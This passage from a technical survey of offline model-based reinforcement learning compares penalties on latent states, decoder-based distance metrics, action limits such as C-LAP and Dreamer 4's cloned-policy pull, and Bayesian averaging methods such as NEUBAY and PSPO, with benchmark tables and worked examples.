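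In individual rollouts, distance from the data and prediction error did not always rise together. In one stretch of a hopper trajectory, the imagined states and actions closely resembled the log, but the predicted dynamics were wrong. In another, the predictions were accurate although the log contained nothing similar. Large distances tended to follow sudden spikes in the error, which suggests that a bad prediction often carries the trajectory away from the data. A rollout could also return to familiar states after a spike.

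Lu and colleagues suggest that pessimistic planners may succeed because they train on unfamiliar situations that the model predicts accurately. This improves the return, but it means a low penalty is only moderate evidence that a situation is close to the data, even when the model's input is the true state.

Their distance measure adds joint angles to velocities as if they had the same units, so fast movements can dominate it. Some imagined states may also be physically impossible, and the researchers had to limit extreme values before the simulator could process them.

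### Feature collapse

Lu and colleagues link the weaker detection of distance to feature collapse, a form of aliasing in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. Researchers have studied it mostly in classifiers. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both usually close to zero. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from some noise, so a classifier can ignore x₂ without losing accuracy. If it does, the inputs (1, 1000) and (1, 0) produce the same features, and no score computed from those features can show that (1, 1000) is unusual.

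Whether the classifier should react to an extreme value of x₂ depends on what x₂ represents. It should react if x₂ is a patient's medical reading, but not if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data are not enough to determine which case applies. The argument for reward-shaped latents that merge situations with equal returns has the same problem.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrated the practical problem with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. An ensemble of classifiers was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes. Far from both crescents it was confident, because its members extrapolated in much the same way. Their own method, DUQ, gives each class a centre in feature space and measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest centre. During training, it adds the term

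λ ( ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1 )²,

where K_c is a score that approaches 1 as the features approach the centre of class c, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. The term penalises a network that reacts too strongly to changes in the input or hardly reacts at all. With it, DUQ was confident only near the crescents. The results were much worse without the term, and also with a version that penalised only excessive sensitivity. On harder image tests, such as telling photographs of objects from pictures of house numbers, DUQ matched or beat ensembles.

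The researchers call their explanation for this success speculative. At any input, the gradient points in a single direction, and the term doesn't stop the network from ignoring changes in every other direction. A 64 × 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, so the representation could still collapse along the 12,287 independent directions that remain.

One can test for collapse by fitting a probability density to the features of familiar data. An unfamiliar input with exactly the same features as a familiar one must also have the same density, so *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) compares the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They overlapped for an unconstrained network but not for a constrained one, so the constrained network did not completely collapse any of the unfamiliar inputs tested. Overlap alone does not prove collapse, because different features can have equal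 densities.

#### Remedies and their costs

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) divides the remedies into those that preserve distances and those that make the features more informative, for example by reconstructing the input. A distance-preserving encoder h satisfies

a‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ b‖x₁ − x₂‖

for some positive a and b. The lower bound prevents two different inputs from having the same features. No continuous encoder can satisfy it for all possible images if the latent state has fewer dimensions than the image, but it might hold on the much smaller set of images that a robot's camera produces.

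Reconstruction was less effective in experiments in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023). Some features that did not help to separate the classes collapsed completely even with a reconstruction term in the loss. Distance constraints reduced the collapse, mostly because of residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Keeping extra features also had a drawback, since a classifier trained on ordinary handwritten digits did worse on coloured ones when the network had to encode colour.

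A constraint based on pixel distance would have a similar drawback in a robot's latent space. It would keep apart the latents of two images that differ only in the traffic behind the robot, so a penalty on those latents could again respond to the traffic.

#### From class labels to rewards

These experiments measured collapse only in classifiers, though they make it plausible in reward-trained encoders too. The analogy is closest for a value-only latent on a task with rare rewards. A reward that only indicates whether the drawer is shut is almost a class label. But a value head must also distinguish a drawer that needs one more push from one that needs five, and MuZero's policy targets can depend on further details.

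However, a feature that affects none of these targets in the log can still collapse. The reconstruction result also suggests that adding a decoder may not repair a reward-shaped latent. This result applies less directly to PlaNet and Dreamer, where reconstruction is a main part of the training rather than an addition to a classifier's loss.

### Nearest neighbours and densities

Instead of asking whether an ensemble agrees, a planner can measure how far a latent state lies from the encoded log. A simple score is the average distance to the k nearest logged examples:

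U(s, a) = (1/k) Σᵢ d( z(s, a), zᵢ ),

where z(s, a) is the latent representation of a state-action pair and the zᵢ are its nearest neighbours in the encoded log. Another option is to fit a density to the encoded log and penalise low values. Both scores respond to a lack of data even where all members of an ensemble happen to extrapolate alike. But like the other penalties on latents, they miss any difference that the encoder has removed.

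They also need a suitable distance d. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that Euclidean distance is unreliable in latent spaces because these spaces contain sharp discontinuities. Suppose the latent states 0, 1 and 2 decode to gripper positions of 0, 1 and 30 centimetres. The middle state is equally far from the other two in latent space, but its gripper position is 1 centimetre from the first and 29 centimetres from the third.

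### A distance defined by the decoder

Tennenholtz and Mannor measure distance by how much the decoder's output changes along a path between two latent states. For a decoder f and a path γ that starts at z₁ when t = 0 and ends at z₂ when t = 1, the path's length is

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ ‖ d f(γ(t)) / dt ‖ dt.

The distance between z₁ and z₂ is the length of the shortest such path. In the gripper example, if the decoded position changes steadily between the three points, the two distances are 1 and 29 centimetres, which match the actual distances.

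The same idea gives a local rule for measuring small steps. The Jacobian J(z) is the matrix that describes how each output of the decoder changes with each latent coordinate. A small step dz has squared length dzᵀG(z)dz, where

G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z).

This is called the pullback metric because it carries distances in the decoder's output back into the latent space. The resulting distances do not depend on the arbitrary scale of the latent coordinates. If one coordinate becomes ten times as large and the decoder is adjusted to produce the same output, the entries of J for that coordinate shrink by a factor of ten and the distance stays the same.

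The decoder in their method predicts a normal distribution for the next state, with mean μ and spread σ. The expected metric then has two parts:

E[G(z)] = J_μ(z)ᵀJ_μ(z) + J_σ(z)ᵀJ_σ(z).

If the predicted position moves by 3 centimetres while its spread grows by 4 centimetres, both at a steady rate, the path has length √(3² + 4²) = 5 centimetres. Entering a region where the predictions become less certain therefore adds distance even if the predicted position does not change. The full method, GELATO, also averages over an ensemble of decoders to account for missing data and includes a latent dynamics model. It subtracts the average distance to the nearest logged examples from the predicted reward.

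#### The four rooms

To show what the metric measures, Tennenholtz and Mannor built a 15 × 15 grid with four rooms and impassable obstacles. They collected 10,000 samples from an agent taking random actions from random positions, and the model learned a two-dimensional latent space from them. The latent states formed four clusters, one for each room, connected by narrow bridges that correspond to the passages between rooms.

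Straight-line distance on the grid makes two squares on opposite sides of a wall look close. Under the pullback metric, the farthest squares were in the room the agent could reach only through at least two passages. The researchers compare this to measuring distance by land instead of by air. Euclidean distance between the latent states partly reflected the rooms but did not rank them correctly.

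The example also shows that the dynamics model determines which states are near each other under the metric. This may be exactly what a planner needs to estimate its error, but the metric is not a neutral measure of where the agent is in the world.

#### Benchmark results

The table compares GELATO with a version that uses Euclidean latent distance and with MOPO. It shows average returns on D4RL, with standard deviations over five training runs for the two versions of GELATO.

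| Robot and log | Pullback metric | Euclidean latent distance | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 685 ± 15 | 544 ± 29 | 677 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,676 ± 223 | 1,320 ± 423 | 1,202 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 574 ± 16 | 815 ± 153 | 1,063 |
| Walker, random | 412 ± 85 | 388 ± 49 | 396 |
| Walker, medium | 1,269 ± 549 | 312 ± 189 | 518 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 1,515 ± 379 | 1,255 ± 310 | 1,296 |
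| Cheetah, random | 2,560 ± 240 | 512 ± 71 | 4,114 |
| Cheetah, medium | 5,168 ± 849 | 4,096 ± 585 | 4,974 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 7,989 ± 2,790 | 7,304 ± 3,780 | 7,594 |

The pullback metric beats Euclidean distance on eight of the nine logs and MOPO on seven, but several of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On the hopper's medium-expert log, it does the worst of the three, and plain imitation reaches 3,907. Tennenholtz and Mannor think the metric adds little on many of these tasks because the tasks' latent spaces are nearly flat, so Euclidean distance is already adequate.

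They report a clearer advantage in simulated driving, where each log held only five episodes. Euclidean latent distance failed badly there, which they attribute to discontinuities in the latent space. The pullback metric also did better than standard uncertainty estimates. Its main practical drawback is that searching for shortest paths made the method about five times slower than using the decoder's predicted variance.

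These scores measure returns, so we can't tell from them whether a policy under the pullback penalty stayed closer to the data. The model learned to predict rewards and logged actions as well as states, so its latents were not trained purely for reconstruction.

#### What happens without a decoder

A value-only model has no decoder through which to measure distance. Tennenholtz and Mannor suggest that one could derive similar metrics from predicted values or rewards, but in their 32-dimensional latent space for D4RL, a metric based on a single predicted number would measure movement in only one direction at each point. Any two latent states connected by a path of constant predicted value would be at distance zero, even if they decoded to quite different scenes.

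One could also freeze a value-only encoder and then train a decoder on its latents. This would give a better-scaled distance between the situations that the encoder still separates. But if the encoder maps two gripper positions to the same latent state, the decoder cannot recover which position produced it.

### Detecting errors in large world models

More recent work tests error signals on a much wider range of tasks. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model, based on the design of Dreamer 4, on video from 200 simulated control tasks. An encoder and decoder first learn to reconstruct images. A separate network then learns to predict the next latent state by starting with random noise and removing it over several steps. The encoder never trains on reward, and the main detection test used the model before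 the researchers added a reward head.

They proposed three error signals that need no extra networks:

- the round-trip residual, which decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result is from the original latent state
- flow instability, which measures how much the prediction keeps changing during the later steps of noise removal
- seed variance, which measures how much the prediction varies when the process starts from different random noise

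All three signals rise when a scene has more movement, so Hansen and Wang divided each one by the usual amount of movement in the scene. They then compared the signals with the quality of 24-frame predictions on about 9,000 held-out sequences. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with prediction quality, meaning that higher signals went with worse predictions.

They also tested how well each signal identifies two kinds of failure. In one, the model mostly ignores the agent's actions. In the other, its predicted video is no more accurate than repeating the last real frame. Random guessing would again score 0.5.

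| Signal | Actions ignored | No better than a still frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in the data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The three signals clearly beat the nearest-neighbour distance, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that error and distance from the data are different things. Their scores in the second column are less impressive than they look, because scene motion alone scores 0.927 there. When little moves, a still frame is a hard prediction to beat, and dividing the three signals by the amount of movement also raises them. Some of their success may therefore come from the division.

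#### Unfamiliar scenes drawn as familiar ones

Some of the model's failures resemble feature collapse even though its encoder learned by reconstruction. Given a maze with a new layout, the model could redraw the agent and the goal in the right places but with walls from a training maze. A planner working from that latent state would choose a route through the wrong maze. The redrawn image alone is not enough to tell whether the encoder lost the new walls or the decoder failed to draw them.

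Reconstruction quality averaged 17.3 decibels on ten tasks absent from training, compared with 38.3 on ten familiar tasks. This gap corresponds to roughly a hundred times as much squared error per pixel on the new tasks. After finetuning with data from the new tasks, quality on them rose to 38.0.

The round-trip residual can in principle miss this kind of error. If the latent state already represents a familiar maze, decoding and re-encoding it may return almost the same latent state. However, the residual did respond to unfamiliar tasks, where it averaged 3.86 before finetuning and about 1.0 after finetuning on human play, so the collapse was evidently not complete.

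Comparing a real image with its reconstruction would be a more direct check, but it requires a decoder, which a value-only model lacks. Even with a decoder, the check works only while the robot is acting, because a latent rollout has no real images to compare.

For four tasks, Hansen and Wang also mapped the residual against the true positions of the agent or an important object. It was highest in places the training data rarely visited, especially at the edges of the visited area. This is direct evidence that an error signal from a reconstruction-trained latent can track how well the data cover the actual environment. They used the signal to seek out unfamiliar situations and collect data there, but did not test it as a penalty that keeps a policy away from them.

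#### Safety filters

The latent safety filter of Seo and colleagues comes closer to that use because it overrides actions that lead towards unreliable predictions. Setting its uncertainty threshold so that 95% of held-out familiar examples fall below it would limit the rate of false alarms on similar examples, but not how many unfamiliar situations go undetected.

The filter's purpose is to avoid failures, not to collect reward, and the tests do not compare it with a filter on reward-shaped latents.

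### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the encoder's training while holding the logged data, planner and penalty fixed, and then measures in true simulator states how far the policy moves from the data. Such an experiment would separate the effect of reward-shaped latents from the other differences among MuZero, TD-MPC2 and Dreamer.

An experiment could use Hansen and Wang's existing dataset, which has images, actions, rewards and behaviour of mixed quality, along with working simulators and access to the true states. Three encoders of equal size could be trained on the same log, one mainly by reconstruction, one by self-prediction with reward and value, and one by reward and value alone. The agent would see only images, and the experimenters would use the true states only for measurement.

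The spread among value heads would be a suitable common penalty because all three models can have such heads, and the heads' predictions are in units of return. LOMPO's penalty would not work for a model like MuZero, which predicts a single latent vector rather than a distribution. Even with a common formula, the same λ could be mild for one latent and severe for another. The experiment would therefore need to test a range of λ values for each encoder, including zero, and compare distance from the data among policies with similar returns.

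The log should also include something that the robot can change but that made no difference to reward in the logged data, such as an object that the operators always left in one corner. The experiment would use two versions of the simulator, one in which moving the object is harmless and one in which moving it lowers the reward in places that the log does not cover. The logs for the two versions would be identical, so any method would learn the same policy from them, up to random variation. The experiment would then show both how far that policy departs from the data and how much reward it loses by doing so.

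Distance to the nearest logged state is one measure of departure from the data, but it depends on how one weighs positions against velocities. Training a classifier to distinguish situations in the log from those the new policy produces, with equal numbers of each, avoids that choice. If D is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the best possible accuracy is (1 + D)/2, which is 80% when D is 0.6 and no better than guessing when D is zero. A classifier trained on a finite sample may fall short of the best accuracy, so its accuracy on new examples gives an estimated lower bound on D.

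Running the classifier on both true states and latent states would show how much of the departure each encoder loses. Suppose it reached 80% accuracy on true states for every encoder, but on latents it reached 78% with reconstruction and 52% with value-only training. The value-only latents would then lack most of the information the penalty needs to detect the departure. If accuracy on latents were similar for all three encoders but a larger λ still failed to bring the policy closer to the data, the problem would be the penalty.

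## Alternatives to a penalty: limiting actions and averaging over models

A penalty on latent states depends only on the information the encoder kept. Some methods drop the penalty and limit the policy to actions like those in the logged data. Others keep many candidate models and train the policy for the best average return across them.

### C-LAP: choosing among logged kinds of action

Most latent models learn what follows an action, but not which actions the operators tended to choose. Alles, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a model that learns both. Their method, C-LAP, works as follows:

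1. An encoder turns images into a latent state z, and a decoder rebuilds the images from it, much as in PlaNet and Dreamer.
2. A second encoder compresses each logged action into a latent action u, and a second decoder rebuilds the motor command from z and u.
3. An action prior learns to predict u from z alone. Its prediction is a normal distribution with mean μ(z) and standard deviation σ(z).
4. The policy outputs a number û between −1 and 1 for each coordinate of the latent action. The latent action is then u = μ(z) + û · ε · σ(z), and the second decoder turns it into a motor command.

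The constant ε sets how far the policy may move from the typical logged action. Suppose the logged pushes on an open drawer average 5 centimetres per second with a standard deviation of 1, and u decodes directly to speed. With ε = 2, the policy can choose any speed from 3 to 7, but not 30, whatever the reward head predicts. Because the limit is part of the policy's formula, it also applies when the robot acts in the world.

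Alles and colleagues compared C-LAP with their own versions of the two penalised latent methods on V-D4RL, the image benchmark:

| Log | C-LAP | Offline DreamerV2 | LOMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, mixed | 52.5 ± 1.3 | 54.6 ± 6.5 | 42.2 ± 3.5 |
| Cheetah, medium | 57.4 ± 0.9 | 16.8 ± 8.7 | 52.3 ± 3.8 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 73.2 ± 8.5 | 9.4 ± 6.3 | 14.9 ± 5.9 |
| Cheetah, expert | 36.6 ± 11.3 | 5.3 ± 1.4 | 8.4 ± 5.3 |
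| Walker, mixed | 34.5 ± 5.5 | 42.5 ± 14.2 | 11.4 ± 5.8 |
| Walker, medium | 54.8 ± 1.2 | 40.6 ± 10.8 | 39.0 ± 5.7 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 93.2 ± 2.2 | 41.0 ± 20.0 | 58.0 ± 5.3 |
| Walker, expert | 68.1 ± 14.0 | 6.1 ± 5.6 | 25.6 ± 17.6 |
| Average | 58.8 | 27.0 | 31.5 |

C-LAP's largest gains are on the medium-expert and expert logs, where the penalised methods had failed. Alles and colleagues claim that it performs best on every log, but Offline DreamerV2 has the higher average on both mixed logs. They did not test C-LAP on random logs because they expect a model of the logged actions to be hard to learn there.

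The comparison leaves out methods that imitate the logged actions without a model. In Lu and colleagues' earlier tests on the same eight logs, plain cloning averaged 49.8 and DrQ+BC averaged 51.7. C-LAP leads these two by 7 to 9 points, compared with 27 points over the penalised methods. Most of that 27-point lead may therefore come from staying near the logged actions, which doesn't require a latent model.

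On twelve D4RL logs for simulated robots, with joint angles and velocities as input, C-LAP averaged 89.3 and MOPO averaged 75.6. MOBILE, which penalises disagreement between the values that different models imply, averaged 92.7 but needed three times as many policy training steps. On four logs from a maze task, C-LAP averaged 69.7, while MOPO and MOBILE, which both use penalties, scored 0.

Alles and colleagues also checked whether the limit prevents overestimated values. On the D4RL walker logs, C-LAP's value estimates stayed close to the values that the log supports, except on the mixed log, where the policy outperformed the data. When they removed the latent actions, returns fell almost to zero and the value estimates rose far above what the log supports. Returns also collapsed when they kept the latent actions but let the policy choose any u. Varying ε between 0.5 and 3 made little difference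 on most of these logs, but training collapsed at ε = 10. C-LAP therefore needs the limit on the policy as well as the generative model of the actions.

### Dreamer 4: a pull towards a cloned policy

A softer restraint lets the policy take any action but penalizes it for differing from a clone of the logged behaviour. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses this restraint in Dreamer 4, an agent that learns to play the video game Minecraft from a fixed log. The log holds 2,500 hours of human play, including mouse and keyboard actions, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field.

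The model first learns to reconstruct the video and then to predict latent states, the same two stages as in Hansen and Wang's model. Next, it also learns to predict logged actions and rewards, which yields a cloned policy and a reward head. Finally, the policy improves in latent rollouts that start from logged moments. Its loss in this last phase is

(1 − α)/|D⁻| · Σ_{D⁻} ln π(a | z) − α/|D⁺| · Σ_{D⁺} ln π(a | z) + (β/N) · Σ KL( π(· | z) ‖ π_clone(· | z) ).

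D⁺ holds the imagined steps whose return was at least as high as the value head predicted, and D⁻ holds the rest. N is the total number of steps, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3. The first two terms make actions from D⁺ more likely and actions from D⁻ less likely, and the third pulls the policy back towards the clone.

If the clone gives a fast push a probability of 1% and the new policy always chooses it, the KL term is ln 100, or 4.6, and multiplying by β reduces it to 1.4. For an action with a probability of one in a million, the weighted term is still only 4.1. The KL term therefore discourages rare actions without ruling them out.

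The loss also ignores how much better or worse than expected a step was. Hafner and colleagues chose this so that tasks with different reward scales would count equally, but it probably limits model exploitation too. A huge imagined reward pushes the policy towards an action no harder than a small one, although it can still inflate the values of earlier states.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from logged data. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 clearly outperformed OpenAI's earlier offline agent, VPT, using a hundredth of the data. A previous version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had found diamonds without human data, but it learned by playing the game for 100 million steps.

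According to the overview, Dreamer 4 succeeded because its expressive model and large, diverse log made predictions accurate enough for training entirely in imagination. The result shows that an agent can learn a long task from images without an uncertainty penalty when the data are this broad. The result is weak evidence about reward-shaped latents, because the encoder learned only by reconstruction.

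### Whether an action limit inherits the aliasing

In C-LAP and Dreamer 4, the latent state determines which actions count as normal. If the encoder merges two situations, the clone or action prior learns a mixture of what the operators did in both. Suppose the log contains fast pushes from the front of the drawer and slow pushes from the side. If the encoder merges the two positions, a fast push from the side counts as normal, even though the log contains none and such a push never works.

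Still, an action limit is less vulnerable than a penalty because the encoder compresses situations but not motor commands. In the original drawer example, the models in an ensemble might all wrongly predict that fast pushes work from the side, but an action prior would exclude fast pushes because the log contains only slow ones.

C-LAP's training also discourages harmful mergers of latent states. The prior has to predict the logged action from the latent state, so merging situations in which the operators acted differently raises the loss. MuZero Unplugged has no such term in Atari because its policy prior learns from search results.

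Staying close to the logged actions also limits where the robot ends up. Let P_π be the distribution of whole trajectories in the world under the new policy, and P_b the distribution under the behaviour policy b. The world responds to any given action in the same way for both policies, so its contribution cancels and

KL(P_π ‖ P_b) = Σ_t E_π[ KL( π(· | h_t) ‖ b(· | h_t) ) ],

where h_t is everything that has happened up to step t. The formula contains no encoder and no learned model. If the sum is K, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most √(K/2), a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. With a divergence of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the distance is at most 0.22. In the room with the loose cable, the share of runs in which the cable reaches the right half could then exceed the behaviour policy's share by at most 22 percentage points, even if the latent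 state omits the cable.

This guarantee holds only if the clone matches the behaviour policy in the situations the robot actually encounters. Suppose the operators steered around the cable whenever they saw it. If the encoder omits the cable, the clone learns an average of steering and driving straight, so even a policy that copies the clone perfectly will sometimes hit the cable. The encoder therefore has to keep whatever influenced the operators' choices. This requirement is weaker than keeping everything that distinguishes logged situations from unlogged ones, but training on reward and value alone doesn't ensure that it is met. Another mismatch is that Dreamer 4 applies its pull in latent rollouts, whereas the formula averages over situations in the world.

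The bound weakens as tasks get longer. To keep the distance below 0.1 over 20,000 actions, the divergence must average no more than one millionth per action. C-LAP's limit provides no such bound, because the policy may repeatedly choose an action that is allowed but rare. If the operators pushed hard one time in ten, they would push hard ten times in a row only once in ten billion attempts, but the limit would still allow the policy to do so.

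### The case against explicit pessimism

Limiting actions still treats departure from the log as something to avoid. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* argues that this can be the wrong goal, particularly when the logged behaviour was poor. Let J(π, m) be the return of policy π in model m, and let M be the set of models that fit the log. A fully pessimistic method such as CPPO solves

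max_π min_{m in M} J(π, m).

The Bayesian alternative gives each model a probability, the posterior, which reflects how plausible the model is after seeing the log. It then solves

max_π E_{m ~ posterior}[ J(π, m) ].

The paper compares the two goals in a game with two levers. Lever A pays out half the time, and the log contains only pulls of A. In an ensemble trained on the log, the models' predictions differ about ten times as much for lever B as for A. With a large enough penalty, the pessimistic agent always pulls A. The Bayesian agent has trained on models in which B is better and on models in which it is worse, so it tries B briefly and then settles on the better lever. It earns slightly less than the pessimistic agent if B is worse and much more if B is better.

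Suppose lever B pays out either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal odds, and the agent has 100 pulls. Always choosing A or always choosing B earns 50 on average. An agent that tries B ten times and then keeps the better lever earns 80 if B is good and 2 + 45 = 47 if B is bad, for an average of 63.5 (ignoring the small chance that it picks the worse lever after the ten pulls). Averaging over models therefore gains nothing here unless the agent can also adapt. To adapt, the policy needs a memory of what has happened since it started acting, although its network weights stay fixed.

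### Long rollouts in place of a penalty

The paper's algorithm, NEUBAY, has no penalty to hold down overestimated values, so it uses long rollouts instead. After H imagined steps, the target for the value estimate is

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_{H−1} + γ^H Q,

where each r̂ is a predicted reward and Q is the estimated value of everything after the rollout. Suppose Q is 100 too high and γ is 0.99. After 5 steps, the error still adds 95 to the target, but after 300 steps it adds only about 5. The target then depends almost entirely on predicted rewards, which are less prone to overestimation if the model generalises well. Long rollouts also reduce the fault that Sims and colleagues found in short ones, where training relies on the values of states it never updates.

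The cost is that the model's errors have more time to accumulate, and NEUBAY relies on several safeguards against this:

- It trains an ensemble of 100 models and uses a single member throughout each rollout.
- It ends a rollout once the ensemble disagrees more than it ever does on the logged data.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the model's internal features to a fixed length, limits how far the predicted state can move per step.
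- The policy trains on a mixture of real and imagined data. A large share of real data limits how much it trusts the model.

NEUBAY still depends on ensemble disagreement, but uses it to decide when to stop a rollout rather than to reduce the reward. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. Lowering the cut-off to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the logged data shortened rollouts, and the average score on D4RL's running and hopping tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5 as value estimates became far too high.

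### Which logs favour averaging

NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven of the 33 logs, three of them by a statistically significant margin. On the D4RL running and hopping tasks, it scored 80.1, close to the best pessimistic method's 83.6. It trailed by more on NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower logs (64.7 against 73.3), and did far worse than the best model-based method on AntMaze, the maze task (28.8 against 64.9).

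NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality logs and 5 of 7 medium-quality logs with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality logs with narrow coverage. The paper describes MuZero Unplugged and similar methods as optimistic because they rely on a single learned model, and predicts that they need even broader coverage.

The developers also added a penalty back without changing anything else, and separately removed the policy's memory. In the table, λ is the penalty's strength. The last two rows leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored about zero.

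| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 0, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL running and hopping | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
| Robot hand, 3 logs | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze, 4 logs | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

On average, the penalty rarely helps, and on the maze it ruins performance. But it produces large gains on some individual logs. On the hopping robot's medium log, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty strength differed between logs.

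Memory matters a great deal on the maze but little on the running and hopping tasks, where NeoRL scores rose slightly without it. On those tasks, long rollouts probably explain more of the success than adaptation does. The developers also tuned two settings for each log by testing policies in the real environment. The competing methods do this too, but a truly offline agent cannot. The developers recommend restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

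### Weighting the models, and planning with a belief

NEUBAY gives all its models equal weight. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, instead give more weight to models that agree with the current value estimates. Their method, PSPO, computes for each model T

F(T) = average of ( Q(s, a) − r(s, a) − γ E_T[V(s′)] )²

over a batch of states and actions, then sets the model's weight in proportion to exp(−βF(T)). The model that generates the next imagined step is a random draw with these weights.

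PSPO averaged 91.2 on 18 D4RL logs, compared with 88.2 for the strongest competitor, and had the best score on 13 of them. Lin and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.029 for the difference, which corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

The PSPO paper describes the method as free of pessimism, but its objective subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence between the new policy and the behaviour policy. PSPO therefore limits actions as well as averaging over models. Removing the KL term lowered scores on every robot and type of log, by 5% to 79%, and removing the weighting lowered them by 2% to 68%.

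Another problem is that the weights measure agreement with the value estimates, not with observed transitions, so they can favour a wrong model. Suppose the value estimates are 9 for an open drawer, 9 for a fast push from the side and 10 for a shut drawer. A model in which that push works implies a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, which matches the estimate exactly. A correct model, in which the drawer stays open, implies 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, a squared error of 0.81. If the batch contains only such pushes and β is 1, the wrong model gets 69% of the weight. The pull towards the behaviour policy limits the resulting harm.

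The average can also come close to using just one model. Lin and colleagues used the entropy of the weights to compute how many of the ten models effectively contributed. The number was about 7 on the hopping robot's medium-expert log, but between 1.3 and 2.0 on the running cheetah at the setting they used.

*Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the adaptation into a planner. An encoder summarises the agent's experience so far as a belief about how the environment behaves, and the model predicts next states and rewards from samples of that belief. The planner draws action sequences from a policy learned offline, gives more weight to those with higher predicted returns, and averages the resulting plans over the belief. It still subtracts a penalty for disagreement within an ensemble, so the method combines averaging with pessimism.

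Planning with the belief raised performance by 11.6% on average across five ways of learning the initial policy. LOOP, an earlier planner without the belief, raised it by 5.3%. LOOP still performed worse when given 16 times as many samples to match the computation.

The gains were larger when test conditions differed from those in the logged data. A walking robot trained with CQL scored 108.9 from ordinary starting positions and 65.0 from unfamiliar ones. LOOP raised the lower score to 86.0, and Reflect-then-Plan raised it to 92.6. When a running robot trained by another method had to climb a steep slope, it scored 2,123 by itself, 3,245 with LOOP and 6,238 with Reflect-then-Plan. On a different hill, it scored only 1,224 with Reflect-then-Plan, so adaptation helped but didn't make the robot reliable.

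### The pessimists' reply

Averaging can mislead the agent if the posterior gives too little weight to a real danger. Suppose 95 of 100 models predict that an unlogged push will return 10, and five predict that it will break the gripper and return 0. The average is 9.5, so the agent prefers this push to a logged one worth 9. If the real chance of breakage is 30%, the push actually returns 7 on average. The weights in NEUBAY's ensemble come from random starting points in training, and nothing guarantees that they match the real odds. A method that plans for the worst case would avoid the push if even one model predicted breakage, whatever that model's weight.

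Both approaches fail if no candidate model represents the danger. Adaptation can't fix this, because a Bayesian update multiplies the probabilities the models already have, so a model with probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. If an ensemble's shared encoder carries no information about the cable, none of its members can represent the danger, and its rollouts would continue as long as the members' predictions agree.

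Adaptation also assumes that the agent can recover from a mistake. It can recover after wasting ten pulls on a bad lever, but not after breaking its gripper, which ends the task. With a correct posterior, the agent would account for that risk and decline to experiment, so this objection again depends on whether the posterior is right.

Averaging over models is unsuited to the narrower goal of staying near the data, even with a perfect posterior, because it maximizes average return. The two-lever agent, for example, succeeds by deliberately trying something the log doesn't contain.

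### Moving these methods to reward-shaped latents

The evidence for averaging comes from agents that receive low-dimensional states directly. On the simulated robots, NEUBAY, PSPO and Reflect-then-Plan learned from quantities such as joint angles and velocities. C-LAP and Dreamer 4 work from images, but their encoders learn mainly by reconstruction. None of these results shows that limiting actions or averaging over models works on latents shaped mainly by reward and value.

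Averaging has one potential advantage there. A penalty that compares predicted latent vectors requires all models to share an encoder, whereas an average needs only their predicted returns. Each model could therefore have its own encoder, and a planner could test the same action sequence in all of them. Suppose nine out of ten models omit the cable and predict a return of 9, while one keeps it and predicts 2. The standard deviation of 2.1 reveals a disagreement that a shared encoder would hide if it omitted the cable. But the average is still 8.3, so the planner would probably need a penalty on the spread to avoid the action. Separate encoders trained on the same log with the same loss may also all omit the cable, because keeping it does not lower the loss.

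NEUBAY's adaptive policy would be harder to transfer to a value-only model. The policy trains on imagined histories of states, and a value-only model has no decoder to turn its latent states into observations. Histories from models with different encoders would then have no common format that the policy could take as input.
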